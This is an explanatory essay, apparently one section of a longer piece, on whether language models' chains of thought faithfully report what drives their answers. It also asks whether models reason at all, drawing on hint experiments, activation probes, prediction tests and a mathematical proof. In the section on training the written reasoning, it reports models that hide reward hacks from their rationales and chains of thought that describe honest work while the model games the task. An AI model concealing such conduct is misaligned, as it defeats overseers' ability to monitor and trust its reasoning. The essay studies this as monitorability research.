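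In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered "yes" in all 25 attempts at one version of the question and in 23 of 25 at the reversed version. It supported both answers by giving different dates for the film *Puratchikkaaran*, whose real release date it had not learned.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the cause. Rewording a question might lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine its answer. In that case, the rationale would accurately report the facts the model used, even though its recall is unreliable. They think it more likely that the model favors an answer before it starts reasoning, partly because the same preference appears across whole groups of similar questions and partly because probes could partially detect it before the chain of thought began.

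Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a larger thinking budget didn't help. With 1,024 tokens, it declined to answer at least once on 55% of the questions, often because it lacked the information. With 64,000 tokens, it declined on only 14%, and in some of the remaining cases it invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

### How a hidden cause appears in the text

A hidden cause can make a rationale unreasonable. When Cox and colleagues steered a model towards "yes", it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, a false step that made the answer fit. In other cases the steps are sound but the answer doesn't follow from them, as in the STaR example where the model argued for the airport but chose the train station. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar fault in 84% of the 45 inconsistent pairs they read from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the model kept the same reasoning for both questions but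 failed to reverse its answer. A careful reader could notice these faults from a single rationale.

Other rationales have no visible fault when read on their own. DeepSeek-R1 changed a fact between the two questions in 79% of its 29 pairs, and changed its argument in 24%. One model in the wider set changed its argument by using the area of the city proper when claiming that a city was smaller, and a larger measurement when claiming the opposite.

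Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe asking GPT-5.2 about a car that will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so the stated principle can't explain both. The model answered each version only once, so the switch could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

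Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model's responses can each appear coherent when the problem only becomes clear from comparing them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how this can happen. As a model writes a chain of thought, it repeatedly chooses which consideration to bring up next, and hidden information can bias each choice without creating a gap in the logic. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes distinguishing this gradual bias from a single illogical step by having the model continue the chain many times from different points and seeing where the distribution of final answers shifts.

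### Detecting the influence inside the model

If the text shows no fault, the model's internal activity might still reveal the influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted the models' responses to hinted questions into three main groups:

- motivated, where the model switched to the hinted answer
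- resistant, where it kept its original answer despite the hint
- aligned, where the hint agreed with the answer it would have given anyway.

Resistant responses are easy to recognise because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned responses are harder to tell apart because both end in the hinted answer, and Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only rationales that didn't mention the hint. They trained probes to distinguish motivated from aligned responses and compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the hinted question, the whole rationale and the answer.

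A probe that used the model's activity before it wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. A probe at the end of the rationale did better than GPT-5-nano for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. When the early probe also had to separate motivated from resistant responses, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, so it still made many mistakes.

Mirtaheri and Belkin used another probe to identify which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, the probe was 99% accurate at the start of the rationale, near chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% accurate at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But a probe could often identify the hinted option at the end even when the model didn't choose it, so this return alone doesn't show that the hint decided the answer.

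The comparison with GPT-5-nano also gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on many labelled examples of the same hints. They may have succeeded by detecting whether the model represented the hinted option as correct, since in aligned cases it would have chosen that option without the hint. That would still help catch motivated answers, but it wouldn't mean the model has an internal record of the hint changing its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on.

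### Omitting the hint while using the steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale can leave out a hint and still contain steps that the model used. In their tests on three small models, when a hint influenced the answer, at least 80% of the rationales failed to mention it. Replacing these rationales with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the rationales that omitted the hint had affected the answer.

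They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the rationale. Let "old" be the rationale the model wrote without the hint and "new" the one it wrote with it. Both effects are averages over many questions:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | question and hint, old) − P(hinted answer | question, old)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question, new) − P(hinted answer | question, old)

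In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old rationale and no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old rationale raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Using the new rationale without the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. Most of the hint's influence therefore comes through the rationale, even if the rationale never mentions the hint.

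When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three question sets. An answer in the metadata mostly had a direct effect. These results support the objection, but they don't make the rationale a good account of the answer, because a reader would see an argument that the model used and still not know that a professor's opinion had prompted it.

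Zaman and Srivastava further argue that many omissions come from compressing a complicated process into a short text. They had the models write many rationales per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k rationales mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of rationales that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but it hardly rose in the small models when the hint was in the metadata or a visual pattern.

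The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because any chance above zero grows with repeated attempts. If each rationale independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 90% of the time. Someone who read only one rationale would still see no mention of the hint in 87% of cases. The flat results for the other hints do suggest that models mention some influences more readily than others.

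### When the model needs to write the steps

The cues that influence an answer without being mentioned may also be limited to those that are easy to use. The evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it omits some of what is relevant to a decision. METR prefers to treat the chain as a scratchpad that helps with tasks requiring memory or planning, rather than as an account of the model's reasoning.

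A model can follow the hint "A professor says C" without any working, but it may need to write out its working if the hint gives the option's number as the remainder of 7 × 13 divided by 4 (an invented example). *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires …* reports that models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but followed complex ones barely more often than they chose the same answers with no hint. This suggests that complex hints are harder to use covertly, but not that models become more open about what influences them. It also offers little reassurance about sentiment or topic labels, where a single word can be a useful cue.

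### Predicting what the model will do next

Planted cues are useful only if models follow them. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on …* quotes a statement in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4 that the model used such cues much less often than earlier models did, making the tests less informative. Mayne and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

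In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and has to guess what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

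If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or 27%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of two-choice questions. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains between 11% and 37%. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. A merely plausible argument should help equally whichever model writes it, so this is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about how the particular model decides.

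The gains still leave most of the predictor's mistakes uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The GPT-5.2 dilemma was one of these cases. An explanation can also predict behaviour without having caused it, just as a person's stated habits may, so this test complements the editing tests but can't replace them.

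### Training on the written reasoning

Training meant to make rationales name what moved the answer can go wrong. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

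During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

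A rough calculation shows how misleading it could be to read the large drop in hacking terms as an improvement. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which 89 were disclosed, there would have been 126 at the end, of which 80 were disclosed. Disclosed hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while undisclosed hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

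Something similar can happen when training does not specifically penalise mentions of hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour learned to hack while their chains of thought described honest attempts to solve the problem.

The shop could make a similar mistake by penalizing rationales that mention the clerk's note. The sorter would probably stop mentioning the note, but the note might still determine its labels. To find out whether the sorter had improved, the shop would have to add and remove notes again and count how many labels changed.

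## What faulty rationales show about whether models reason

It is tempting to take a faulty rationale as proof that the model behind it doesn't reason. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The rationale is invalid or empty.
2. A system that was reasoning would have written a valid one with some content.
3. So the model only imitates reasoning.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each kind of fault causes trouble for at least one of them.

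### Testing the premises

An unreasonable rationale is invalid, but people also write invalid arguments when they reason. In the Winogrande example about Jeffrey and Hunter, the model may well have based its answer on a false step, which would be an inference error.

A conclusion that contradicts the steps is harder to explain this way. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a Google Gemini model that was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. The model wrote that 1776 is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year, so it is a leap year, but then concluded that 1776 was a normal year. Something other than those steps presumably produced the answer. This is only one response, though, and GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly when The Decoder's reporter tried the question.

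An off-topic rationale is neither invalid nor empty, so the argument that faulty rationales show a lack of reasoning doesn't apply to it. The rationale about Sun's conferences makes sense in itself and at worst shows a misjudgement of relevance. A tester could check whether a model responds to the deciding point by changing only that point. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel came late but the shop had not charged for express shipping. If the shop's model still argues for refunding the fee, it is probably reacting to the word "express" alone.

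Even a model that reasons would write a trivial rationale when there is nothing else to say, as with a clearly negative film review. Triviality is better evidence that a model isn't reasoning when the rationale omits a step it could have included, as in the question about Willie Davis's position. Even then, the model could have taken that step without writing it down.

Faulty rationales can still count as evidence of imitation. Their weight depends on how often a reasoning system would produce the same fault:

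odds of imitation afterwards = odds before × P(fault | imitating) / P(fault | reasoning)

In an example with invented numbers, an imitator writes trivial rationales for 60% of clear film reviews and a reasoner for 50%, so one trivial rationale multiplies the odds that a model is an imitator by only 1.2. The imitator contradicts its own steps on 10% of arithmetic problems and the reasoner on 1%, so one contradiction multiplies those odds by 10.

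### Approximate retrieval

The better arguments for imitation rely on patterns across many answers. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, so it can combine pieces of that text in new ways and can also reproduce them incorrectly.

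Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have shown a candidate's analytical skill the first time an interviewer asked it, but now it mostly shows who has practised on lists of interview questions.

To separate memory from planning, Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 problems about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30%. They then disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, although such changes don't affect ordinary planning programs. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words. It doesn't show that later models do the same, and people would probably also find the disguised version harder.

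Kambhampati's view of newer models is less absolute. In Quanta Magazine, he places reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares their written steps to mumbling to jog your memory, where the words matter only if they help you recall something useful.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues express a similar idea as an inequality. If T is the task and A is the extra text, A helps when

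P(model solves T | T and A) > P(model solves T | T alone)

The inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a reader. But it also holds when A is a sound argument that the model follows, so we can't use it to tell which is happening. The paper presents this account as a speculative direction for research.

### The "mirage" experiments

If models mostly reproduce familiar patterns, they should fail when a problem differs from their training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this on models they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models had to apply two operations to a short string of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns ABCD into BCDA. The models learned to write the result of the first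 operation and then the final answer.

The models got the whole chain right every time when the test used combinations of operations from training, but only 0.01% of the time when it used a new combination of familiar operations.

In one test, the models trained on every combination of steps except moving the first letter to the end twice. On that combination, they always wrote the correct first step but almost never the correct answer. Given ABCD, a model would write BCDA and then presumably shift each letter along the alphabet, because that step had always come next in training.

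In another test, the models learned the two operations in one order and then had to apply them in the reverse order. All their answers were right and all their steps were wrong. This is possible because the order makes no difference to the result:

- changing the letters first gives NOPQ, then OPQN
- moving the first letter first gives BCDA, then OPQN.

The models apparently ignored the order in the question and wrote the steps they knew. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of unfaithfulness. But OPQN follows from NOPQ, so the written step may accurately record how the model got there. The model failed to follow the instructions, which is a different fault from unfaithfulness.

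Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

Some of the other failures are weak evidence about whether models reason. In two of the settings, the test could involve an operation that had never appeared in training, and the models scored zero. They had no information about what that operation did, so a person with the same training would have failed too. Further training on the missing combinations, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, was enough for a model to start handling them.

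The paper also gives a mathematical bound, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term for sampling error

B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the test problems differ from the training problems. The bound is an upper limit on error, so it guarantees low error when Δ is small but doesn't predict high error when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, which the error can't exceed anyway. Even a model that reasoned perfectly about unfamiliar problems would satisfy the bound.

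Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. Goedecke also doubts that results from a model with about 600,000 parameters would hold for much larger ones. The current version of the criticized paper partly addresses this doubt by reporting similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters after fine-tuning. The objection about computation still stands, and it limits what these experiments can show about a model that tries several approaches to a problem.

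### Ann, Sam and valid conclusions

A valid conclusion doesn't prove that a model reasoned, either. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) argues this about base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

The table shows how a hypothetical model would continue six short arguments after the word "Therefore". The model has only two behaviors, both of which researchers have found in real networks. It continues with whichever name the text has not yet repeated, or it follows a word with whatever came after it the last time that word appeared.

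| First sentence | Second sentence | Continuation | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
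| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |

In the top row, "Ann" has appeared twice and "Sam" once, so the model writes "Sam" and then copies "made dinner". In the last two rows, "Sam" has appeared twice, so the same habits produce "Ann had lunch". The model ignores "if", "either" and "and". Someone who saw only the first four rows might conclude that the model had learned logic.

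Chan and colleagues then gave 13 real base models 7,600 prompts like the top row and 7,600 like the fifth. Most of the models wrote the predicted continuation for most prompts of both kinds. A few did so less often, but Chan and colleagues read their output and found muddled versions of the same sentences, with no sign that the models had detected the fallacy. The results are consistent with the two habits, but the researchers didn't examine the models' internals to check that the habits were responsible.

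"Do Language Model Rationales Reflect Reasoning or Only Imitate It?" doesn't claim to settle whether language models can reason. It argues that a base model's invalid conclusions aren't good evidence of poor reasoning, because its training never favoured correct answers over likely text. A base model may continue a question with a wrong answer, just as a textbook may print one to explain the mistake. The paper also argues that findings about base models can't be assumed to apply to models trained to follow instructions, since that training does select for correct answers.

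The model that wrote the 100 faulty rationales falls somewhere between these two types. Zhu and colleagues started with a base model, and their training favoured correct labels but not valid steps. Such a model could plausibly have learned more about how rationales sound than about how to make them valid.

### The case for reasoning

A well-known critical paper from Apple reported in 2025 that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles above a certain complexity. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong, that they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem.

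Bubeck has an obvious interest in saying so, but his general point is fair. Much of the evidence for imitation comes from old or small models, including the 100 faulty rationales and the disguised block puzzles. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such findings may not apply to the latest systems. But newer models still have some of these problems. For example, GPT-5.4 almost never changed its sentiment label when a tester deleted one of its written steps.

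The strongest evidence for reasoning comes from problems that no one had solved. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which form 8 such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. Erdős found a finer grid that produces slightly more pairs and conjectured that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

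In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this. It showed how to arrange n points, for infinitely many values of n, so that at least n^(1+δ) pairs are one unit apart, for some fixed δ > 0. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no surrounding program to search for proofs.

Memorised form doesn't explain this result well. The model could not have retrieved the whole proof, because nobody had written it. Will Sawin explains in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments by nine mathematicians, why familiar patterns would also have been a poor guide to the central idea. Erdős's grid uses whole numbers extended by the square root of −1. The natural way to generalise it is to choose a different number system and let the grid grow, but this gives the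 same bound Erdős found, and so no reason to think the choice of system matters. The model's construction instead keeps the size limit fixed and moves through ever larger number systems.

Luck is also a much weaker explanation here than in classification, because a long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, and experts checked this proof.

### How much the proof establishes

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, asks how hard the proof was to find. He suggests measuring difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, roughly as

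2ᵏ + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time needed to work out the rest. An expert with no hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so every extra bit doubles the search. One hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample, which few people had seriously done because most believed Erdős. Another would be to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers's impression is that the full list is fairly short, and that it would be longer for a famous human proof about a related problem.

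This is compatible with a version of Kambhampati's view, in which a model with an enormous memory tries one combination of known ideas after another. But the model still has to do the work measured by t, which is fitting the ideas together without a mistake. If approximate retrieval includes that work, it includes much of what we call reasoning in mathematicians. According to a column from the Mathematical Association of America, the model worked with ideas that mathematicians had already explored, but a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

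OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the successful result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. That error rate matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the next proof, but less when deciding whether the model reasoned in this one.

The proof is also limited evidence about the written chain of thought. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone can look at the chain, but OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts rewrote with the help of another model. Arul Shankar found that most of the thoughts in it were attempts at a counterexample. The model went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. This looks like reasoning, though the editing may have made it tidier. Gowers allows that a lot of "actual thought" could be going on behind each written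 step.

The model still very likely used what it wrote. According to Scientific American, it produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculation, and a proof that took so much work would be hard to find without building on earlier text.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a position between Kambhampati's and Bubeck's. She told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do work better than ordinary language models, but that the text they produce isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them, and much of it isn't useful and can be removed. These claims are compatible because "the model reasons" can mean at least three things.

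- **The model reasons.** Somewhere in its computation, it draws conclusions from information in steps that build on each other.
- **It reasons in the written text.** Later steps and the answer use what earlier steps say.
- **The text reports its reasoning.** A reader can learn from the text what led to the answer.

A model can do some of the work outside any meaningful text, as DeepSeek V3 did when it solved small systems of equations more accurately after a row of filler. A model can also reason in the text without fully reporting what influenced it, as when one used its rationale but left out the professor's opinion that had shaped it. And the text can report something the model relies on even if writing it down made no difference, a possibility that the unlearning experiments left open.

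A trivial rationale for a film review suggests that the model didn't reason in the text, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model can reason. The unit distance proof is strong evidence that a model can reason and fairly good evidence that it did so in writing. The proof provides hardly any evidence about whether chains of thought are honest reports, since a valid proof doesn't have to describe how anyone found it.

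The usual vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. In a 1976 paper described in Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against giving part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND". He advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. A "chain of thought" would benefit from a similarly neutral name. If we call it "text before the answer", we need evidence from editing or timing tests before we can say the model thought in it.

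### The human comparison

People also explain their own answers badly. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Participants were sometimes unaware that something had influenced their response, and sometimes unaware that it was there at all. Outwardly, a model does much the same when its rationale leaves out the professor's opinion.

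If people can reason and still give an incomplete or mistaken account of their reasoning, then a poor rationale doesn't prove that a model wasn't reasoning.

The comparison with human explanations is limited, however, because a chain of thought comes before the answer. It is closer to talking through a problem aloud than to explaining a decision afterwards. Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish the two, and cite Nisbett and Wilson only on explanations given afterwards. The flaws in how people explain past decisions are therefore a poor justification for a model that writes out its steps first and then does not use them.

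A shared weakness doesn't make the text safer to rely on, either. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who couldn't check a model's answers trusted them more after seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, whether or not the answers were correct.

Goedecke argues that people also lean on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and struggle outside their own field, so the "principled reasoner" that critics have in mind doesn't exist. That is a good reply to the general complaint, but people may not share some of the models' faults. Few people who could move the first letter of a four-letter string to the end would fail with five letters, as the small models did.

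A better test would compare people and models on the same task. The shop could ask its clerks to write a reason for each of the 200 messages before choosing a label. Someone could then sort the faults in a mix of the clerks' reasons and the model's rationales, without knowing who wrote which. If the clerks' reasons for the clear messages are just as trivial, the messages are probably the cause. If only the model contradicts itself or argues from a charge the customer never mentioned, the shop can't attribute those faults to the task.
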